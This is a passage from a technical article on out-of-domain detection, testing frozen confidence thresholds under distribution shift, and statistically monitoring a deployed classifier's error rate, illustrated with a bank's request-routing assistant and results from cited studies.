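The filter defers the instruction if this is below a chosen level $\delta$. With 99 calibration instructions and $\delta = 5\%$, it defers the new instruction only if it is among the four farthest of all 100. If the new instruction is exchangeable with the calibration instructions, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is deferred is 4%. Ties can only lower this chance. In general, the filter defers a familiar instruction with probability at most $\delta$.

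The proof does not guarantee that the filter catches unfamiliar instructions. A filter that deferred 5% of instructions at random would satisfy the same limit and let through 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure with finite data can detect every shifted input.

Their experiment also shows that detection can depend on the direction of the shift. They calibrated the system on instructions of one complexity and tested it on another, aiming to accept wrong translations for at most 10% of all instructions. When they calibrated on medium instructions and tested on complex ones, the filter cut this rate from 12.3% to 7.6%. In the opposite direction, the rate was 15.1% with or without the filter, because the medium instructions did not stand out from the complex ones. Even with the filter, the rate also exceeded 10% in two of the three tests without a shift.

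A detector can also fail by being too cautious and deferring every input. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, which can harm salmon. They added a support gate based on Mahalanobis distance. If a day's data are farther from the training data than 95% of the training days were, the gate raises the estimated risk of error to at least 50%. The system assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review, so at that level of risk it sends the day to a reviewer.

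Yu and colleagues applied the system to ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The gate flagged every day at every station, while Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. Reviewing every day was the best policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming a reviewer who never makes mistakes and has unlimited time. When the researchers fixed the share of days sent to review, no policy was consistently best. The gate detected that the stations were out of domain but did not provide a reliable way to choose which days to review.

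They call the gate "a conditional fail-safe, not a robustness guarantee". One drawback is that it also flags days at the original site. The share of later days flagged there rose from 1.2% to 16.6% as they moved the cutoff from the farthest 1% of training days to the farthest 20%.

### When detection can be learned

Collecting more in-domain data can't remove the limit on detection unless the bank also makes assumptions about out-of-domain requests. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 work on when a learner trained only on in-domain examples can approach the best detector in a given class, whatever the out-of-domain data turn out to be.

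Catching outside inputs before the threshold is applied can be impossible when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose 20% of familiar customers and 60% of outside customers write "card problem, please help", and the bank counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a share $\pi$ of customers are outside ones, flagging the message is wrong for $0.2(1-\pi)$ of all customers and letting it through is wrong for $0.6\pi$. Flagging is better only if $\pi$ is above 25%. The bank can't work out which choice is right from its familiar requests, because they look the same whether $\pi$ is 10% or 40%.

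Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when in-domain and out-of-domain inputs don't overlap. This happens when there are infinitely many possible inputs but the detectors being considered have limited flexibility, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size do. A detector has to draw a boundary beyond the examples it has seen, and some out-of-domain inputs may fall just within that boundary.

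Some assumptions make detection learnable again. If familiar and outside inputs never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, detection is learnable with a flexible enough class of detectors. When there are only finitely many possible familiar populations, detection is learnable if and only if a condition Fang and colleagues call compatibility holds. It requires that, for each familiar population, a single detector be close to the best both on the familiar data and on every outside population that might accompany it. Compatibility is plausible for far data, such as photographs with clearly different subjects and styles, but not for the bank if some outside customers write the same messages as familiar ones.

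In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtain more positive results with a weaker definition of learning, non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require one sample size to be enough for every case. Several problems that are impossible under the stricter definition then become learnable, but a bank that doesn't know which case it faces may not know when it has enough data.

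### What a detector is worth to the bank

In the earlier example, where 10% of requests were out-of-domain, the error rate among accepted answers was 7.2%. Suppose the bank adds a detector that passes 95% of familiar requests, and that whether a request passes is unrelated to the assistant's confidence. If the detector also passes 12.6% of out-of-domain requests, as the energy score does on its easiest test set, the error rate falls to 2.7%. If it passes 64.4%, the best result on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the error rate falls only to 5.6%. That 5.6% is probably too low for near misses, because the features that make the assistant confident about the freeze request may also make the request look familiar to the detector.

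The extra work is modest in this example, with staff reading another 36 familiar requests per thousand that the policy would otherwise have accepted. Energy needs only the logits that the assistant has already computed, while the distances require stored averages or examples. A filter that runs before an expensive model can also save money. Wang and colleagues' filter avoided 31 to 474 later model calls per 150 shifted instructions.

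That is a good reason to use a detector against far inputs, as long as the bank still tests its threshold on labelled outside requests. The bank should also run the calibration requests through the detector and certify the detector and threshold together, because the detector changes which familiar requests reach the threshold.

A detector that uses only the input cannot catch a pure conditional-outcome shift. After the bank moves standing orders to the bills team, requests about standing orders have the same logits, embeddings and nearest neighbours as before, so the detector still accepts them.

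## How should out-of-domain inputs be evaluated separately?

A team can measure how its acceptance policy handles out-of-domain inputs by holding the policy fixed and running it on several labelled test sets, one for each kind of change it expects. It still needs these tests if it uses a detector, because near misses such as the freeze request can pass both the detector and the threshold. The team has to keep the results for each set separate, since an average over all the sets depends heavily on which set is largest.

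### Freeze the policy first

Before looking at any test results, the bank fixes everything that affects whether the assistant's answer is accepted: the model version, the list of intents, the confidence score, the threshold and the detector's cutoff. If it then raises the threshold because the phone results look bad, the phone set has become tuning data, and the bank needs new phone requests to test the new threshold. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule in a framework for deciding when a business can deploy an AI agent. A policy that fails the final test isn't adjusted on the same cases, and any change requires new cases.

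The number format can also change the results of an evaluation. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, found that softmax probabilities close to 1 often round to exactly 1, so many predictions tie for the highest confidence. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69% with 16-bit numbers. This rounding doesn't affect a threshold of 0.9, but it can greatly affect a threshold very close to 1.

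### One test set for each kind of change

For a new source, the bank collects transcripts from its phone line. For a later period, it sorts typed requests by date instead of shuffling them, and tests on the months after the calibration set ends. For degraded input, it adds typing errors to ordinary requests or deletes words from them, and makes separate sets for mild and severe damage.

The bank needs at least two test sets of unknown-class requests. One holds requests unrelated to banking, which the policy will probably defer. The other holds requests for banking services that the assistant doesn't cover, such as the temporary freeze. Staff who handle deferred requests will know many of these, but the bank should also search accepted requests, because the ones that the assistant got wrong with high confidence were not deferred.

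If real examples are scarce, the bank can create some by leaving an intent out of training. Jaeger and colleagues did this with house numbers and wildlife photographs, leaving 40% of the classes out of training and using them as new classes in the test. The bank could train a copy of its assistant without the "lost card" intent and see how many lost-card requests the copy accepts. This tests only the copy, so it can't replace a test of the assistant that customers will use.

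The bank should not test on requests it used to train the model or detector, or to choose the threshold. If it trained a "none of these" class on requests from one online forum, it should test on requests from somewhere else. It should also draw each test set at random from the population it wants to describe. A hand-picked set of difficult requests is useful for finding faults, but its error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on next month's phone calls.

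Staff should label the requests without seeing the assistant's answers, since a confident wrong answer might sway them. When the target error rate is only a few percent, labelling mistakes can be as common as the errors the bank is trying to count. A second person should therefore check every apparent confident error and a sample of the apparent successes.

### What to report

Suppose the policy accepts 260 of 500 phone requests and gets 18 of those 260 wrong. The acceptance rate is 52%, the error rate among accepted requests is 6.9% (18/260), and confident errors make up 3.6% (18/500) of all phone requests.

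The bank needs the error rate among automatic actions to judge how far it can trust them, and it needs confident errors as a share of all requests to estimate how many customers are harmed. That share can be small even when many of the automatic actions are wrong.

For unknown-class requests, the error rate among accepted predictions is always 100%, so it is uninformative, and the acceptance rate serves as the failure rate. If "none of these" is a possible answer, the bank leaves it out of this count because choosing it is correct. Allahyar and colleagues similarly distinguish, for GLiDE, between an "I don't know" that the model selects as its answer and a deferral that the application imposes afterwards.

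### How many requests each set needs

The bank can apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to confident errors as a share of all requests. If the policy makes no confident errors on 300 independent requests, the bank can say with 95% confidence that such errors make up at most 0.99% of requests in the population sampled. The bound does not apply to other populations. One error raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. To show a rate below 0.1%, the bank would need 2,995 requests without a confident error.

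The bound on the error rate among accepted answers is looser. If the policy accepted only 60 of the 300 inputs, that bound is 4.9%, because only those 60 could have revealed a mistake. A policy that accepted none of the 300 would get the same 1% bound on confident errors, but the test would provide no evidence about the accuracy of its accepted answers.

The 300 requests must also be independent. Suppose 30 customers each sent ten nearly identical requests. In the worst case, the bank has only 30 separate observations, and the bound is 9.5%. Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs on one case as a single case, and require the analysis to account for any grouping by patient, customer or site.

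If the bank wants the bounds on six sets to all hold at once with 95% confidence, it needs the Bonferroni correction again. A clean result on 300 requests in a set then gives a bound of 1.6%, and a bound of 1% requires a clean result on 477 requests in each set.

### Why AUROC and pooled averages hide the failure

AUROC compares scores across all pairs of familiar and outside requests, while the policy uses one threshold. In one hypothetical system, 10% of outside requests score above every familiar request and the other 90% score below every familiar one. In another, every outside request scores above the lowest tenth of familiar requests and below all the rest. Both systems have an AUROC of 90%. If the bank sets the threshold to accept 80% of familiar requests, the first system accepts 10% of outside requests and the second accepts none. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce the first system's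 10% until the system has deferred every familiar request.

AUROC can also rise when a method makes the classifier worse. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method may add new errors that are easy to detect, which raises the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a method called ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a simpler one that averages 50 randomly thinned versions of the network. But the averaging made the classifier more accurate, and accepted error, averaged over all thresholds, was 6.7% with it and 7.3% with ConfidNet.

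Pooled accuracy is no better as a guide. Suppose the bank tests two assistants, A and B, on 1,000 ordinary requests and 300 unknown-class ones. Both get 900 of the ordinary requests right and, inevitably, all 300 unknown-class requests wrong, so each has a pooled accuracy of 69%. At the chosen threshold, both accept 800 ordinary requests, with 16 errors, but A accepts 30 of the unknown-class requests while B accepts 180.

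B even has the higher pooled acceptance rate, at 75% against 64%. To see what the difference means in use, the bank can put the separate results into the mixture formula from the discussion of certificates and try a range of out-of-domain shares.

| Unknown-class share of requests | Accepted error, A | Accepted error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
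| 10% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 17.5% |

With a 5% limit, A is safe until about a fifth of requests are of unknown classes, and B only until 4% are. The bank may not know the true share, but it can probably judge whether 4% is plausible. These figures use the measured rates. For a more cautious estimate, the bank can replace A's 10% acceptance rate on unknown classes with its upper bound, about 13%.

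### Separate or joint evaluation?

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, object to treating out-of-domain detection and error rejection as unrelated tasks. A perfect detector still accepts in-distribution inputs that the model gets wrong, and an imperfect one rejects in-distribution inputs that the model gets right. They therefore test in-distribution inputs, altered inputs and inputs from unknown classes together, and measure the share of all inputs accepted and the error rate among those accepted.

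In their joint test, they mixed ImageNet photographs with photographs of other classes and made the threshold steadily stricter. For most confidence scores, the error rate among accepted photographs eventually rose again, almost to its level when every photograph was accepted. This did not happen with nearest-neighbour distance or with two scores based on the gap between the top two classes before the softmax. Neither a test on ImageNet alone nor an AUROC for detection would have revealed the rise.

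The problem with a joint test is that someone has to choose the proportion of each kind of input. Liang and colleagues list 50,000 familiar ImageNet photographs and 17,256 of unknown classes, so unknown classes make up 26% of the total. In their wildlife data, 84% of the images come from new camera locations. These proportions reflect the sizes of the available datasets. A user who expects 2% of inputs to be of unknown classes can't calculate the error rate to expect from a single figure for a 26% mixture.

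Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that researchers often say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then score out-of-domain detectors on whether they recognise unfamiliar data. Jaeger and colleagues instead label every prediction as right or wrong and use those labels throughout, but report each kind of shift separately. The table gives some of their results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, as accepted error averaged over all thresholds. The bottom three rows mix familiar images with images of new classes, and leave out familiar images that the network misclassified.

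| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (the trained classes) | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three new-class sets and worse on everything else. If all the results were combined into a single average, the choice between the two scores would depend on how many images of each kind the researchers included.

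The bank can meet the objection to separate evaluation by running every test set through one frozen policy, with the same threshold and the same definition of failure (an accepted wrong answer). A frozen policy decides on each request independently, so mixing the sets wouldn't change any decision, and the bank can calculate the joint result for any mixture. This wouldn't work for a policy that adjusts its threshold as requests arrive, since its decision on one request could depend on the others.

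A joint figure is still convenient for researchers who want to rank many confidence scores. Liang and colleagues use it to compare what the scores could achieve, and leave the choice of a threshold to future work. A bank that already has a threshold has a narrower question, which it can answer better with the separate results.

### Shifts that nobody listed

A team can only build test sets for changes it has thought of. Leave-one-domain-out testing gives some idea of how the model will perform under other changes. Suppose the bank has labelled requests from its website, app, email and branches. It trains the model and chooses the threshold using three channels, tests on the fourth, and repeats until it has left out each channel once. The bank has to retrain the model every time, because emails aren't out-of-domain for a model trained on them.

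Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test on thresholds for four groups of software tools, and a rule that worked on three groups often exceeded its limit on the fourth. Each round of such a test produces a different threshold, so the test checks the method for choosing thresholds. The bank's final threshold, chosen using all four channels, still needs its own tests.

The number of channels also limits what the bank can conclude, however many requests each one contains. Suppose all four held-out channels meet the error target and can be treated as random draws from all the channels the bank might ever add. The bank could then say with 95% confidence only that at most 53% of such channels would miss the target. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 channels that all meet the target. The assumption of random draws is also optimistic, because companies tend to open the channels most like their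 existing business first.

Simulating changes to existing data is easier than collecting data from new channels. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) train a second network to decide which predictions to accept. They train it on data altered in various ways, then test it on other kinds of alteration. They want the confidence of accepted predictions to match their accuracy, which is a different goal from keeping errors rare. Their method reduced calibration error, measured over all acceptance rates, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler rules such as accepting the most confident predictions. They don't expect their alterations to represent every possible test population, and they say that good results on new kinds of alteration aren't guaranteed.

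The bank has no bound for any shift it hasn't listed. It might test phone calls, later months, typing errors and unsupported services, and then find customers pasting in scam messages to ask whether they're genuine. A message that reads "your card has been stolen, move your savings now" contains strong signs of two intents, but the customer wants neither. The bank can add a test set for these messages once it knows about them. Until then, its report should name the kinds of request it knows it hasn't tested.

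### How READY and GLiDE test their policies

Chatrath and colleagues give an unusually complete example of testing a frozen threshold. They ran 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, such as determining whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the agent gave one of four verdicts and a confidence. Two of the verdicts were kinds of "indeterminate", and these counted as successes when they were correct.

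They split the cases at random into two halves of 375. For each agent, they used one half to choose the threshold that sent the fewest cases to human review while keeping the system's estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target. Reliability here means the share of all cases that end with the right verdict, assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified if the lower confidence bound on reliability was at least 76%. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the 5-point margin and 46% qualified without it.

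Two agents in the study come close to the example of assistants A and B. On the cases used to choose thresholds, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 72.8%. On the other half, Sonnet 5 qualified while sending 29.6% of cases to review, and GPT-5.4 while sending 39.2%. The published figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts and 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. GPT-5.4 qualified only because the assumed reviewers were more accurate than its accepted verdicts. It needed reviewers who were right at least 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 needed only 67.7%. Good reviewers can make up for weak automatic decisions, so a reader who cares about those decisions also needs the error rate among accepted verdicts.

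All 750 cases come from one benchmark, and the random split makes the two halves alike. Chatrath and colleagues say that qualification applies to the population tested and doesn't guarantee the same reliability after a shift or a change in the mix of cases. If the population changes materially, their framework requires a team to rerun the agent and repeat the whole procedure.

GLiDE's evaluation includes new domains but doesn't test the confidence threshold on them. The leaderboard that Allahyar and colleagues use has two hidden test sets, one with new questions on familiar kinds of task and one with domains that don't appear in its public benchmarks. GLiDE V1.2 scored 68.3 on the familiar kinds of task and 76.3 on the new domains, and the developers never saw the questions. This is good evidence that the model can make decisions outside the public benchmarks.

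Allahyar and colleagues report results for different confidence thresholds on a single pooled sample and don't break down errors among accepted answers by domain. At a threshold of 0.9, confident errors make up about 1.5% of all answers. If one subject supplied a tenth of the sample and all of these errors, 15% of its questions would have received a confident wrong answer. Nothing suggests that the errors are this concentrated, but the pooled figures can't rule it out. Allahyar and colleagues also say that one benchmark can't establish robustness across all distributions.

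Both evaluations could cover out-of-domain inputs with a modest addition. Chatrath and colleagues could run their frozen thresholds on records from other hospitals, and the leaderboard's maintainers could publish the acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted predictions for each hidden set.

### A results table and a claim it supports

The bank's results might look like these invented figures, which use a threshold of 0.9. The upper bounds are in brackets, and each holds separately with 95% confidence.

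| Test set | Requests | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted error | Confident errors, share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, same months as calibration | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 16 | 2.0% (3.0%) | 1.6% (2.4%) |
| Typed, three months later | 500 | 390 (78%) | 11 | 2.8% (4.6%) | 2.2% (3.6%) |
| Phone transcripts | 500 | 260 (52%) | 18 | 6.9% (10.1%) | 3.6% (5.3%) |
| Typed, with heavy typing errors | 300 | 60 (20%) | 0 | 0% (4.9%) | 0% (1.0%) |
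| Unsupported banking services | 300 | 120 (40%) | 120 | 100% | 40% (44.9%) |
| Unrelated to banking | 300 | 3 (1%) | 3 | 100% | 1% (2.6%) |

The table has no row for the total because the bank will never receive inputs in that mixture. If the bank wants accepted error below 5%, the assistant passes on all three typed sets with known intents, though only narrowly on the one with typing errors. It fails on phone transcripts, so staff should keep reading those for now. Requests for unsupported services are the most urgent problem, because they arrive through the same typed channel as supported ones and the policy accepts 40% of them.

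The bank could then write:

> We fixed the threshold at 0.9 before testing version 3 of the assistant. On typed requests from the calibration months, accepted error was 2.0%, and we are 95% confident that it is below 3.1% for that population. On phone requests it was 6.9%, which is above our limit. The assistant also accepted 40% of requests for banking services it doesn't cover, always wrongly. At the measured rates, accepted error on typed requests will exceed 5% if more than about 6% of them are for services the assistant doesn't cover. We have not tested other languages or pasted messages, and we make no claim about them.

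## Can monitoring after deployment catch the failure in time?

Monitoring can reveal a shift that nobody thought to test for, but usually only after the system has acted on many of the resulting errors. If the bank's staff check 20 accepted requests a day, they need more than eleven days to have a good chance of noticing that the error rate among accepted requests has risen from 2% to 5%. Signals that don't require labels can be available sooner, but they may not change when the model makes confident errors.

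Ordinary software monitoring won't help much. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that a system can stay available and return valid responses while its predictions get worse. When the assistant cancels the card of a customer who wanted it frozen, the software runs as designed and logs no error.

### Signals that need no labels

The bank can monitor the inputs, for example by testing whether this week's message lengths or embeddings have the same distribution as those in the calibration set. Phone transcripts would trigger such a test on their first day, but so would many harmless changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested a network on visibly altered images of handwritten digits. Only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error by more than the 10% they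 had chosen to tolerate.

Input tests can also miss harmful changes. Like out-of-domain detectors, they miss pure conditional-outcome shifts, in which the outcomes for given inputs change but the distribution of inputs does not. Yu and colleagues list these shifts as outside the scope of their gate. Input tests could also miss a few dozen freeze requests a day written in ordinary banking vocabulary, because these would barely change the overall statistics.

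The deferral rate is easy to record, and a sudden jump is worth investigating, but errors among accepted requests can rise while the rate stays stable. Suppose the assistant normally accepts 800 of 1,000 daily requests, with 16 errors, and then 50 of the thousand become requests for services it doesn't cover. If the policy accepts 80% of those too, it still accepts 800 requests, but about 55 are now wrong. The error rate among accepted requests rises from 2% to 6.9%, while staff still read 200 requests a day. If the policy accepts all 50, staff read ten fewer requests and the error rate reaches 8%. Average confidence can also miss the failure. If the new requests all get 0.97, as the freeze request did, the average rises if it was below 0.97.

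The bank's audit has to draw accepted requests at random. Staff already learn the right answers to deferred requests by handling them, but if every freeze request passes the threshold, none will be among those deferred. Checking only the accepted requests with the lowest confidence would miss the freeze requests too.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

Some methods use confidence scores to estimate the error rate itself. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled calibration data to find a threshold $t$, separate from the acceptance threshold, for which the share of scores below $t$ equals the error rate:

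$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i < t] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \ne y_i]$$

The estimated error on new data is then the share of new scores below $t$.

Three of the bank's ten example requests got wrong answers, so $t$ must be set with three scores below it, and 0.70 works. Only two of those three scores belong to errors, because the assistant was right about the gas at 0.55 and wrong about the electricity at 0.92. The method only requires the number of scores below $t$ to match the number of errors. If 45% of next month's requests score below 0.70, it estimates an error rate of 45%.

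The estimate is right only if the number of scores below $t$ still equals the number of wrong answers after the shift. Suppose the assistant gets 300 of 1,000 requests wrong and 300 scores lie below $t$. Now replace a random 100 of the requests with freeze requests, all answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.97. About 270 scores now lie below $t$, so the estimated error falls to 27%, but the actual error rises to 37%.

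Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every shift. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if we also make an assumption about the shift that determines how the right answers depend on the new inputs. Their example uses two bell curves, but a simpler one uses two messages. Suppose half the bank's customers have lost a card and half want their balance. Of those who lost a card, 60% write "Card problem, please help", as do 20% of those who want their balance. Everyone else writes "please check my account". The assistant predicts "lost card" for the first message and "balance" for the second, and is wrong 30% of the time.

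Next month, the share of customers who write the first message rises from 40% to 52%. If each message still has the same chance of meaning a lost card (covariate shift), the error rate is 29%. If more customers have lost cards, but those with and without lost cards write as before (label-prior shift), the error rate is 36%. The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, so any error-rate estimate based on them alone must be wrong in at least one.

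The method still did well on many benchmarks. After temperature scaling, its estimates for the CIFAR and ImageNet photograph collections were off by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. On photographs of new subtypes within known classes, the average error was 7 to 20 points.

### Recent tests of label-free estimates

Newer methods improve the estimates but still make large errors under some shifts. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested average thresholded confidence on 197 shifts, including skin images from seven outside datasets. Its estimates were off by 4.4 points on average, and by 3.5 with a separate threshold for each predicted class. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes of one dataset, existing methods were off by 27.0 points and the class-by-class versions by 21.7. They say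 that no estimate can be guaranteed under arbitrary shift, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

Label-free estimates of a model's performance can be least accurate when the model is failing badly. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used radar recordings of ships and buoys off the Chinese port of Yantai, made over three days in varying seas. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on 70 others. They grouped the tests by true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so that a large number of easy recordings couldn't outweigh the hard ones. When the task was to tell targets from background, average confidence was off by 32 points and average thresholded confidence by 27, and both methods greatly overestimated how well failing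 detectors performed.

The best version of Zang and colleagues' own method was off by only 2 points. It compares the detector's outputs with the mix of correct answers in the original data. If lost cards used to make up 5% of the bank's requests and the assistant now predicts them for 12%, at least 7% of all its predictions must be wrong, as long as customers' needs haven't changed. That is a strong assumption, because a wave of pickpocketing could make all the lost-card predictions right. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss errors that leave the overall mix unchanged.

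*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes another approach, which monitors disagreement between models. The method limits false alarms and detects harmful shifts reliably only under certain assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs.

The radar and skin-image studies used data that already had labels. They show how closely an estimate follows accuracy, but not how soon the operators of a live system would have noticed a problem. Monitoring without labels also gets relatively little attention. It accounts for 2.5% of the monitoring goals in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry sources, compared with 18.8% for detecting a loss of performance.

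### How long a labelled audit takes

Labelling a random sample of accepted requests avoids these assumptions, and unlike adaptive conformal inference it doesn't need a label for every prediction. Suppose accepted error is normally $p_0 = 2\%$ and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to $p_1 = 5\%$, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of audits is

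$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 190$$

This estimate is slightly optimistic, because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of errors. With 190 audits, the bank has to set the alarm at eight errors to keep false alarms below 5%, and the exact chance of detecting the rise is 74%. To reach 80%, it needs 226 audits and an alarm at nine errors. Priye and colleagues use the same exact calculation to predict how often a certificate will succeed. In 432 simulated settings, their predictions were off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

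The table shows what 226 audits mean in practice if the policy accepts 800 requests a day and the error rate among accepted requests jumps to 5% just as the audit begins.

| Audits a day | Share of accepted requests | Days needed | Errors acted on by then | Of these, due to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 11.3 | 452 | 271 |
| 80 | 10% | 2.8 | 113 | 68 |
| 200 | 25% | 1.1 | 45 | 27 |

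The number of errors a bank acts on before the audit finishes depends on the share of requests it audits, not on its traffic. A bank with ten times as many requests that also audited 2.5% of them would finish in just over a day, but it would still have acted on 452 errors by then.

These figures assume that staff can label a request on the day it arrives. If they learn the right answer only when a customer complains a week later, the bank acts on another 280 errors. Smaller rises in the error rate take much longer to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% needs about 1,400 audits, or 70 days at 20 a day, and the assistant makes about 1,680 errors in that time.

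### Checking the results every day

The calculation assumes the results are checked once, after the last audit, but a monitor has to keep running. When nothing has changed, each batch of 226 audits has about a 4% chance of a false alarm. At 20 audits a day there are 32 batches in a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 73%.

Recalculating an ordinary confidence bound after every audit can push the false alarm rate above the bound's stated limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard bound with a nominal 10% failure rate. It kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it continuously, more than 10% of the simulations soon had at least one false alarm.

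One solution is a Bonferroni correction with a smaller allowance for each successive look. The bank could allow a 3.0% chance of a false alarm at the first look, 0.8% at the second and 0.3% at the third, with the whole endless series adding up to 5%. This is valid but wasteful, because it ignores the overlap between today's data and yesterday's. A confidence sequence makes better use of the data. It is a series of lower bounds $L_1, L_2, \dots$ on the error rate $R$ that all hold at once with high probability:

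$$P(\text{there is some } t \ge 1 \text{ with } R < L_t) \le \delta$$

The bank can then look after every audit and stop whenever it likes.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine betting against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, which grows by a factor of 2.5 (5% divided by 2%) after each error and shrinks by a factor of 0.969 (95% divided by 98%) after each correct answer. If the error rate is 2%, the average factor is

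$$0.02 \times 2.5 + 0.98 \times 0.969 \approx 1$$

The bettor therefore can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so the bank can use 20 as its alarm level.

Five errors in the first 40 audits bring the stake to about 33, so the bank could detect a severe failure in two days. If accepted error is 5% from the start, the alarm takes between 184 and 240 audits on average, about as many as the single test needs. To get a confidence sequence, the bank plays a similar game against every possible error rate. It rules out a rate once the stake against it reaches 20, and the lowest remaining rate is the lower bound.

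Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, whatever kind of shift occurs. The test needs true labels, but they can arrive late.

If the data keep changing, this guarantee applies to the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of good results can delay an alarm. In the betting game, 500 audits at the normal error rate typically shrink the stake to about 0.002, and the bettor then has to win back the loss. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every audit and raising the alarm as soon as any test does. This guarantees an average of at least $1/\delta$ audits before a false alarm, which is only 20 audits, or one day, when $\delta$ is 5%.

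The bank has to set $\delta$ to 0.0001 to get an average of at least 10,000 audits, or 500 days, before a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 5% then takes up to about 620 audits on average, or a month at 20 audits a day. The assistant makes about 1,240 errors in that month.

### Combining audits with tests before release

Audits sample the requests customers actually send, in proportions the bank could only guess before release. They can also turn up kinds of request nobody listed, such as the pasted scam messages. If 1% of accepted requests are of a new kind and all get wrong answers, staff who check 20 a day will see one about every five days, long before they can show that the overall error rate has risen. Auditors should therefore record why each answer was wrong, and a serious error should prompt a search for similar requests among those already accepted.

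Auditing for freeze requests after release would still be a poor substitute for testing them beforehand. The bank's test on unsupported services revealed the problem before the assistant had cancelled anyone's card. An audit can reveal it only after a customer has made the request, and cancelling a card is hard to undo.

For a new source such as the phone line, staff can at first check every accepted prediction before the software acts on it. If the policy accepts 260 phone requests a day, the bank gets its 226 labels on the first day without acting on any errors the staff catch. Staff can then check a smaller share of predictions if the results are good enough.
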